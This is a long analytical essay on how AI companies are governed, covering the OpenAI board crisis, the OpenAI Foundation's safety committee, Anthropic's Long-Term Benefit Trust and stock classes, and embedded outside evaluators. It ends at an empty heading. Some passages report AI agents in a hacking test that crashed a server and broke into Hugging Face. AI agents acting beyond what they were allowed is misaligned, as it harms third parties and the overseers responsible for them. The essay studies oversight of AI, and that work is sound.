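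Google bought DeepMind, then a small London laboratory, in January 2014. The founders had made an ethics and safety board a condition of the sale. Elon Musk hosted the board's only meeting, at SpaceX in 2015. By the end of that year he had helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor. Google never published the board's membership or powers.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal status. One of their ideas was a structure used by nonprofit organisations, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without a deal. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain.

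DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power because Google owned the laboratory and covered its losses, including £477 million in 2019. They could threaten to resign, but they would have had to leave the laboratory's research and computers behind. Sebastian Mallaby tells the story in a biography of Demis Hassabis, one of the founders. The publisher, Penguin Random House, advertises the book's "unprecedented access", so the book may present the founders' side more fully than Google's.

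### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

The consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. The Vermont company was known for supporting progressive causes, and its share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak. To win the deal, Unilever agreed that an independent board would protect Ben & Jerry's social mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026), describes how the contract divided power.

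Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. These nine had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand, and they decided where the company's charitable money went. Unilever appointed the other two directors and the chief executive, and controlled finance, operations and anything the contract didn't mention. The independent directors could therefore object to a deal, but everyone who negotiated deals or ran the website worked for a chief executive Unilever had chosen.

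The two sides kept their disagreements private for about twenty years. The directors sometimes considered suing, but they also had some success. By their account, they persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, whose loss would have devastated the local economy.

The open conflict was about Israel, where a local businessman, Avi Zinger, had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. The independent directors wanted to end sales in the West Bank and other territory that Israel has controlled since 1967. According to Fried and Reiter, Israeli law prohibited Zinger from refusing to sell there while selling in the rest of the country. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew his licence, which expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive added a sentence promising to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The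 board told NBC News the same day that it had not agreed to that.

More than thirty American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Unilever also quickly lost almost $10 billion in market value. It is hard to say how much of that loss the directors caused, because Unilever published disappointing results and warned about rising commodity costs in the same week. Its chief executive announced his retirement the next year, but by then he had also failed to buy another company's consumer health business, and an activist investor had joined the board.

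The directors of Ben & Jerry's had tried to end Avi Zinger's licence to sell its ice cream in Israel and the territories, which was about to expire. Zinger sued, and in June 2022 Unilever, the parent company, settled by giving him permanent ownership of the business there, with the right to sell the ice cream under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The directors sued Unilever, which promised in the settlement to support Palestinian almond farmers. A 2023 amendment set the amount at $2 million a year for at least ten years. But the directors went back to court in 2024, alleging that Unilever had broken its promises. Unilever denied this.

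Unilever separated its ice cream brands into a new company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified the chair of Ben & Jerry's independent board, Anuradha Mittal, and two other directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. The board was supposed to choose its own members, but within weeks of the change in ownership only the owner's two appointees were left. The former directors are challenging the changes in court.

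### OpenAI's nonprofit board

OpenAI's nonprofit directors had much more legal power to protect its mission. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations, which soon proved too small for its plans. In 2019 the directors moved its work into a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. Under the "capped-profit" rules, investors and staff could earn up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and any profit beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors controlled the subsidiary completely and owed their duty to the mission of building safe AI for everyone's benefit.

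OpenAI warned investors that they might lose everything and should think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". But in planning documents from early 2023, Microsoft aimed for a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion, roughly seven times its money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes beforehand. The board's chair, Greg Brockman, resigned in protest.

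The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, and replaced her two days later with Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming site Twitch. When an executive argued that the board could not have a duty to let the company collapse, one director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. The director was probably right legally. But the directors could not pursue the mission without researchers, and Microsoft had just offered Altman and his colleagues jobs.

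On 20 November about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati and Sutskever both signed it. The board gave in on 22 November. Altman got his job back, every director except D'Angelo left the board, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to its meetings.

### What the witnesses said in 2026

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused it of betraying its charitable purpose, came to trial in spring 2026, and most of the people involved testified. The directors turned out to have a much fuller case against Altman than they had made public. Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence against him and had put it in a 52-page document, which CTech reports the board had asked for. Sutskever confirmed in testimony that he had written to the board of a "consistent pattern of lying",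 according to *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026). Toner said the directors had acted on a pattern that included Altman's resistance to their oversight. She had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). Altman denied being dishonest.

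The testimony also showed that some of the 700 people who signed the staff letter shared the board's worries. Sutskever said he had signed it to keep the company from being destroyed. A former employee who had worked on safety told the jury that she signed because she expected everyone to end up at Microsoft otherwise, and she thought Microsoft would care less about safety.

Microsoft's offer was serious. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the legal work for a new subsidiary was finished within 24 hours, and that hiring OpenAI's people and matching their pay and shares might have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That would be about $32 million for each of OpenAI's 770 employees. California Insider reports that Toner said the offer "changed the calculus" for the directors because it made the staff's threat to leave much more credible.

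Nadella said that Microsoft had no formal power over OpenAI's board. Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 people for the new board, and OpenAI initially chose none of them. But Nadella objected to two other candidates because of their ties to Google and Amazon, and neither joined.

He was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, according to The Next Web. If there were none, the directors had to supervise one of the world's most important AI companies part-time, using information from the executives they were supposed to check. The jury ruled against Musk on 18 May but did not settle whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

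### Too little or too much

Critics usually expect mission guardians to do too little, reasoning that a company that needs money and talent will drift towards profit whatever its charter requires. Fried and Reiter agree that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Investors can judge ordinary directors by the company's profits and vote them out. But nobody can measure "benefit to humanity" well enough to reward guardians for achieving it, and nobody can dismiss them for a serious mistake. Guardians may then cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", hurting investors and damaging their own cause.

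Directors' attempts to put a mission above investors have reportedly backfired twice. Ben & Jerry's directors tried to restrict sales in Israel but ended up making them permanent. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman because they thought he could not be trusted to run a safe company, but he returned and most of them left. Sutskever and Murati later left to start competing companies. Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, that the directors were not necessarily bad people or wrong to act, but that their attempt to increase safety seemed to have reduced it.

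The Ben & Jerry's example is stronger because the licence can be compared before and after. At OpenAI, nobody knows what would have happened if the board had not fired Altman. Sutskever had been unhappy for a year and might have left anyway. The directors' mission was also to benefit humanity, not to retain OpenAI's safety researchers, who may do as much good elsewhere. Fried discloses having given expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts.

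Two cases can't show how often such arrangements fail. If each had an even chance of surviving, both would fail a quarter of the time. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well for decades, as they did at Ben & Jerry's. Their method also makes success hard to see, because a private objection, like the one over the Waterbury factory, may leave almost no record, while a public fight leaves court records.

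OpenAI's directors also handled the dismissal badly, which might explain the result better than their legal position does. They had 52 pages of evidence and published none of it. They told their largest investor almost nothing and appointed two interim chief executives in three days, the first of whom joined the revolt. A board that had prepared its staff and investors might have kept enough of their support to survive. But Fried and Reiter could reply that people who are accountable to nobody get little practice in explaining their decisions.

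### Why foundations last at Hershey and Novo Nordisk

Foundations and trusts also control some large and successful companies. A charitable trust has roughly 80% of the votes at the chocolate maker Hershey, and a foundation appoints most of the shareholder-elected directors at the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk. Both companies have outside investors, but the members of the trust's and foundation's boards choose their own successors.

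Fried and Reiter reply that these guardians want much the same thing as the investors. The Hershey trust exists to pay for a school, and the Novo Nordisk foundation funds medical research and other good causes. Each needs its company to keep paying dividends. The guardians therefore seldom have to choose between the mission and profit, whereas a board that stops a dangerous AI model gives up sales. Other companies, such as Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia, have missions that may cost money, but they have no outside investors to object.

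| Company | Outside investors | Mission likely to cost them a lot | What happened to the guardians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hershey | Yes | No | Still in control |
| Novo Nordisk | Yes | No | Still in control |
| Bosch, Mozilla, Patagonia | No | Nobody to bear the cost | Still in control |
| Ben & Jerry's | Yes | Yes | Independent directors gone after 25 years |
| OpenAI, 2019 structure | Yes | Yes | Most directors gone within five days of acting |

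This reply is fair, but it weakens the argument that guardians do too much. The guardians in the table lost power only where they tried to make investors pay for the mission, as one would expect if investors were simply stronger.

### Did the money win?

On that reading, the guardians at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI failed because they had too little power to carry out their decisions. Ben & Jerry's directors could refuse to renew a licence, but Unilever owned the business and could give it to the licensee. OpenAI's directors could dismiss anyone, but Microsoft could hire the whole staff, many of whom had shares that would be worth far less if the company collapsed. Google faced no such fight over DeepMind because it had never given anyone the power to overrule it.

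Toner's testimony about the job offer supports this reading, as does the way Magnum removed directors it supposedly could not remove. The motive is less clear, because at least some of OpenAI's staff signed the letter for reasons other than money. Microsoft also didn't get the directors it proposed, so it had less control over the outcome than one would expect if money alone had decided it.

The two explanations are compatible, since guardians can choose badly and also be too weak to carry out their choices, but they lead to different remedies. Fried and Reiter favour letting a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians, as Anthropic's founders arranged for its trust. They accept that this makes guardians more likely to do too little. If the guardians were already too weak, letting investors dismiss them would make the main problem worse. Such guardians would need their own staff and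 money, and early access to information that executives would prefer to withhold.

They might also do better with narrower decisions. Dismissing a popular chief executive gave OpenAI's employees a leader to follow to another company. Delaying one model for three months would give them much less reason to leave, and investors less reason to help them. Neither of the two public fights tested such a veto. The closest case is the Waterbury factory, where a limited objection apparently worked.

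Even if such a veto worked, Fried and Reiter expect that rivals without guardians would take up any profitable projects a guarded company abandons. They also doubt that many companies will choose guardians who are fully protected from investors. According to Gioino, neither Sutskever nor Murati gave their own new company any such guardians.

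## The bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic from within

The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can now block individual model releases without dismissing anyone. OpenAI's 2023 board never tried to use this power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can't block a release itself, but it chooses most of the company's directors, who can.

### What the attorneys general made OpenAI promise

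In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The nonprofit would have kept some shares and run charitable projects in areas such as health care and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, could object because OpenAI was a Delaware charity headquartered in California. Under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. Jennings and Bonta spent about a year on their reviews, and OpenAI dropped its original plan during that time. In late October 2025 the attorneys general allowed a revised plan in return for 20 commitments.

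The main terms appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025):

- The Foundation alone appoints the directors of the for-profit company, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and must ignore investors' returns.
- The Foundation's safety committee can demand precautions, up to halting a release, even when a model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
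- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get.
- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including that chair, must have no seat on the company's board.

The second term goes further than the law on public benefit corporations. That law lets Anthropic's directors weigh the cost of delaying a dangerous model against the danger, but OpenAI's directors must ignore the cost. The rule covers everything that members of the safety committee decide, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that had campaigned against the original plan. On other matters OpenAI's directors still balance competing interests, and the company has not explained how it decides which matters concern safety. A contract with the Pentagon, for example, might count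 as a safety matter or as ordinary business.

The nonprofit also gave up a good deal of power. It no longer runs the whole business, and it lost the right to govern any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that OpenAI builds. The old terms had kept such AGI from Microsoft. OpenAI still promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. But that promise is in its charter of principles, not its certificate of incorporation, so Not For Private Gain doubts that it legally binds the company.

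Investors kept some power over the board. A two-thirds vote of the company's shareholders can also remove directors, though shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Just after the restructuring, the Foundation owned 26% of the stock and Microsoft about 27%. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation voted no, the others would need 90% of the remaining votes to reach two-thirds, so Microsoft could have blocked a removal too. The board appears to have nine members, so investors could remove up to three in the first year, and the Foundation would then choose the replacements. This gives investors little control, although a director who wants to keep the seat might still avoid upsetting them.

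### What the safety committee has done

Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He testified about its work on 12 May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he said that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that many of its requests for more data had also held up a release, and that nobody had pushed back.

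Kolter was under oath, so his account is the best available evidence that an oversight body inside an AI company can slow it down. But outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for minor delays, such as a week for more test results, rather than anything as disruptive as cancelling a launch while a rival was winning customers.

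The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test of the committee, whose role in the events leading up to it is unknown. OpenAI's staff had at least two chances to stop the testing that preceded it. On 27 June they connected suspicious activity by AI agents to a test of hacking ability, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests three days later. OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about either event.

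The committee's best-defined power, to halt a release, might not have helped anyway, because the agents did their damage during testing, before release. A reader of the forum LessWrong raised this problem when discussing the committee, arguing that most of the danger from a very capable model comes from training it and running it internally. The agreements do let the committee oversee how OpenAI develops models and require "mitigation measures", which could include shutting down a test. But to act in time, the committee would have to hear about a problem while the engineers were still calling it minor.

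After the break-in, the committee oversaw OpenAI's internal review, and in August the company promised to add safeguards and rewrite its Preparedness Framework, the safety rules for its most dangerous models. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, despite committing to review it every year. The framework therefore did not mention the committee's power to halt a release. It also deferred the safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities to a later version, and OpenAI had already rated its Astra model critical for hacking.

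In May 2026 OpenAI published a second, narrower framework to comply with California and EU law. It applies mainly to models that customers use, while the older framework also covers models that only OpenAI's staff use. OpenAI can face penalties under California's SB 53 if it breaks the narrower framework. The committee may therefore matter more than the law for models kept inside the company.

OpenAI has since shown more restraint. It abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not meet its safety standards, according to Parkiet's *Przychód OpenAI o niemal 20 mld dolarów mniejszy, niż oczekiwano*. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September to work on safety, which it said put it at a real competitive disadvantage. It isn't clear whether the committee ordered, requested or only heard about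 either decision. If the managers acted alone, they deserve credit, but their decisions don't show that the committee's oversight works.

### Nine people on both boards

In September 2026, several weeks before the deadline, the Foundation named Paul Christiano as its second director without a seat on the company's board, and he also joined the safety committee. Christiano led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human intentions until 2021 and later tested models for the US government. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors, including Sam Altman, still sit on both boards. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirement but not its intent.

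The overlap matters less for safety decisions than for others, at least on paper, because a director who must consider only the mission on one board and owes loyalty to the same mission on the other has no conflicting duties. Habit and relationships can still create a conflict. The nine directors spend part of their time trying to make the company succeed, and they would have to judge their own earlier decisions if a plan they had approved turned out to be dangerous. The attorneys general required annual training on the two roles, which seems a modest remedy.

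Some directors also have money at stake in OpenAI's suppliers and customers. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring, and Altman and the director Adam D'Angelo owned shares in Cerebras. Altman has stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. Two directors appointed in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run financial companies that are significant customers. The customer ties are less worrying, because a bank that relies on OpenAI's models wants them to be reliable as well as new, while a chip supplier gains whenever OpenAI trains a bigger model.

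The Foundation has far more money at stake than any director. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that stock made up $140.2 billion of that total at the end of 2025. A 10% fall in the share price would have cost the Foundation about $14 billion, or roughly 340 times the $41 million it gave in grants that year. The directors receive none of this money, but they can have good reasons to want the charity to be rich. For example, a delay that protects the public from one danger might cost the Foundation money it had planned to spend on curing diseases.

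Not For Private Gain also criticizes a warrant that gives the Foundation more stock if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years, because the deadline rewards speed. This seems a smaller problem than the stake itself. A tenfold rise over fifteen years is about 17% a year, and delaying one model by three months would have little effect on whether OpenAI reached it. The warrant would matter more if the directors were deciding whether to give up a whole line of research.

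The committee's bigger weakness may be a lack of resources. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public sign that it has any staff of its own, although the agreements require the company to supply the people and resources the Foundation reasonably needs. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money, and by September it still had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have been describing the committee. Still, without investigators of its own, the committee mostly sees what OpenAI's executives choose to send it.

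Outsiders can't check much of this. In September Not For Private Gain reviewed the 20 commitments and judged that OpenAI was complying with five. It presumed compliance with another eight, largely because nothing public suggested otherwise. Three looked like possible breaches: the mission-only rule, the resources for the Foundation, and the requirement for a majority of independent directors. The other four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. One of those four requires OpenAI to report publicly, at least once a year, on progress towards its mission. The first report was due around the end of October 2026 and does not seem to have appeared by early December.

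The attorneys general have better access than the public. Senior executives must be available to them at least quarterly, and members of the Foundation's board twice a year. OpenAI must also give them 21 days' notice before it reduces the Foundation's rights. They could go to court if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons. California's attorney general has begun investigating the Hugging Face break-in.

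### How Anthropic's trustees get their power

Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company says it designed the arrangement so that trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic and could balance the public's interests with the shareholders'. The Trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

Four of the seats were filled in late October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke used to chair the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served less than five months. Anthropic (2026) had announced the appointment of a fifth person,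 the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, in January, but he was no longer listed.

The trustees' power comes from a single share that lets them elect and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, a majority of the board. They can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, themselves, as NDTV Profit points out, but they could replace their four directors with people who would. They could delay a model the same way. However, the process is slow and public, and the trustees would have to find four suitable people willing to fight the founders.

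The trustees have not always filled every board seat they control. Jay Kreps, one of their directors, resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that his seat was still vacant on 7 October. By leaving it empty, the trustees gave up their majority. The board then had three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so Amodei would have decided if the board had split evenly over whether to release a model.

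Because the Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company", which does not need an independent committee to nominate directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. The board's safety and risk committee consists of two directors elected by the Trust: Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, though Narasimhan should have relevant experience from the drug industry, where companies abandon expensive products because of bad test results.

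### Five classes of stock

Anthropic divided profits and votes among five classes of stock, which it described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to go public:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
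| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

Anthropic added the founders' share late. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares Anthropic's seven drafts of the filing and finds no founders' share in the first draft, which left control with the Trust. In September 2026 Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The change protects the company from new shareholders who might want it to take more risks. It also gives the founders power that doesn't depend on the trustees.

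The founders have more than 50.1% of the votes because they also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 243 million of these shares for each founder, or 1.7 billion in all. The founders own 10% of the company but a somewhat larger part of Class A, because the company's stock also includes Class N shares, such as the 5% that Anthropic put into a fund for public benefit. Their Class A shares therefore give them at least 5 of the other 49.9 percentage points, bringing their total to about 55%. Everyone else has at most 45%, so outsiders can't win a general vote if the founders vote together.

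Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the special share, so four of them can decide. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes are cast for a proposal, 60% of the special share's votes also go to it, and it passes. Public shareholders therefore have a real say only when no majority of founders agrees.

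Donating stock won't reduce the founders' control. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would cut their combined stake from about 10% of the company to 2% but leave the 50.1% unchanged. The donations would make them less dependent on Anthropic's value than most founders are, but each would still have a large stake, worth about $6 billion at the share price of early December.

The founders' special share lapses once the number of founders in the founders' company has stayed below three for 90 days, so at least five would have to leave first. The Trust's share has no end date. After the founders' share lapses, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder. The trustees should then have more power than they do now.

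### Who could overrule the Trust?

For years the main criticism of the Trust was that investors might be able to abolish it. *AI Lab Watch*, which also scored the companies' safety work, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the rules for overruling the Trust, and so had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. A later post, *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, found that changing the Trust's powers in the charter required a supermajority, but its author still had the same concerns.

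Reports before the listing put the threshold for removing the Trust at 85% of the votes. loops found no provision in the September 2026 charter that would let shareholders remove the Trust over the trustees' objection. The charter allowed the Trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several classes agreed. Any power to remove the Trust against its will was presumably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A voting agreement, also unpublished, might limit whom the trustees could appoint.

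The effect of an 85% rule would depend heavily on which votes counted. If the founders' special share counted, they could block a removal on their own, and they could force one with two-thirds of the outside votes (30 of the other 45 percentage points). If only Class A shares counted, the founders would probably hold slightly less than the 15% needed to block a removal, but outsiders could succeed without them only if almost every other shareholder voted for it. Many small shareholders never vote, so that would be nearly impossible if the threshold applied to all shares rather than to votes cast.

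In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the October filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust, presumably with the employees' Class E shares. If that is right, the danger is that the people whose work the Trust is supposed to check can overrule it. Investors could not abolish the Trust by themselves, which answers much of the older criticism. But a Trust that tried to replace Amodei would face opposition from the founders and staff, much the same alliance that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, and this time they would have formal votes.

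The arrangement has some advantages. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity, so the people with the most influence are giving up the most money. They also understand the models better than a former central banker does. Somebody would need a way to stop the trustees if they made a serious mistake, such as handing control to directors who wanted to speed up. Anthropic describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says it wants flexibility in case circumstances change.

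### Comparing the two guardians

| Yardstick | OpenAI's Foundation and safety committee | Anthropic's Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The chair gets what the company's directors get, but the committee has no known staff to look further | Advance notice of some steps, such as transferring a very capable model; otherwise it depends largely on its directors |
| Authority | Can halt a release, and appoints all the company's directors | Elects and removes most directors, but can't stop a model directly |
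| Freedom from financial interest | Owns about a quarter of the company, and nine of its eleven directors sit on both boards | No share of the profits, and trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest |
| Technical capacity | Two AI researchers, both part-time | Experts in health, security, economics and physics |

OpenAI's committee has clearer powers and better experts, but Anthropic's trustees have much less reason to care about the share price. The committee also has a thin record of using its power, while the Trust's known decisions are all appointments. The trustees aren't necessarily passive, since a director they chose may have objected to something in private. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who can't judge a test result themselves have to decide whether to trust the people explaining it, who will usually be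 Anthropic's staff.

The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI is also more answerable to the public than Anthropic's Trust, because two attorneys general can enforce its duties. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general had the same opportunity to set terms for the Trust.

Neither body is independent in the strict sense. The Foundation does not qualify because it holds a stake in OpenAI. The Trust comes closer. It is largely independent of investors but much less independent of Anthropic's founders and staff, and it may not be able to overrule the company for long if they resist.

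How each body picks its members is a separate problem. Insiders can choose people who will rarely disagree with them, which weakens oversight even if no conflict of interest arises later. One-year terms put more pressure on Anthropic's trustees, since colleagues who find a trustee difficult can apparently wait a few months and elect someone else. But it isn't obvious who should choose instead. Investors would want trustees who cared about returns. A government could use its appointments to punish a company that had refused a military contract, as Anthropic did. Letting trustees choose their own successors avoids both risks, but then nobody outside the body can replace a weak trustee.

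Christiano's appointment shows that insiders sometimes choose a critic. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026) estimated a 15% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years, and said that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk acceptable. He owns no OpenAI stock. The OpenAI Foundation called him an independent voice and said its governance was stronger with people who challenge prevailing assumptions.

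Some readers of Christiano's statement were not reassured. One argued that working with OpenAI had made safety researchers, including him, less honest in the past. Another pointed out that he had signed a promise to OpenAI not to criticise the company when he left in 2021 and had never disclosed this publicly, though the reader found his explanation reasonable. Others thought it useful to have somebody with his views inside, even if he had to speak more cautiously in public.

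The appointment also deprived the government of one of its most experienced model evaluators. Christiano kept his job at the government's AI testing centre but had to withdraw from all its model evaluations. He advised people to judge OpenAI, like every other developer, by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

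## Outside evaluators and regulators

Auditors who depend on a company for their next job have a reason to overlook its wrongdoing. The strongest evidence of how much this matters comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting factories had to hire a certified private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly picked about half of 473 factories and changed the auditing system for them over two years.

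Half the factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. These auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers repeated the measurements at some factories, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit. The factories they audited cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, and the worst polluters cut it most.

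The trial changed several things together, so it can't show what random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. But some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than their characters. The factories also had a strong reason to respond to an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator could close them.

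### Access on the company's terms

Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. They can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can insist on redactions in narrow categories. METR can object to these publicly without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's permission to publish its findings.

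In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Apollo has six people and four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers.

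Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, and the outside assessors clearly have less than that. None of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May without understanding its wider significance, so an assessor may need to hear from people who are not on the list. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

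Under the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication, but Apollo's terms don't let OpenAI redact a finding just because it's unfavourable.

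Donors pay for METR's work, and it takes no fee from the companies. The companies give it free access and computing credits, which it also uses for its own research, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It is less clear how OpenAI's other assessors cover their costs. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it is in no danger of running out of money. But both companies choose their own evaluators, so METR risks losing access that it could not get any other way, much as a strict auditor in Gujarat risked losing a client.

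Anthropic wants evaluators to have no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR meets the financial requirement better than the operational one. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people are too few to audit a frontier laboratory, and that reading its internal documents could take up most of their time.

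September's White House accord did little to change who picks the evaluators. Its signatories agreed to have an independent outsider check their safety controls and report to a board committee, but the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Neither the accord nor the companies' own agreements let an evaluator stop a release.

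### What METR found at Anthropic

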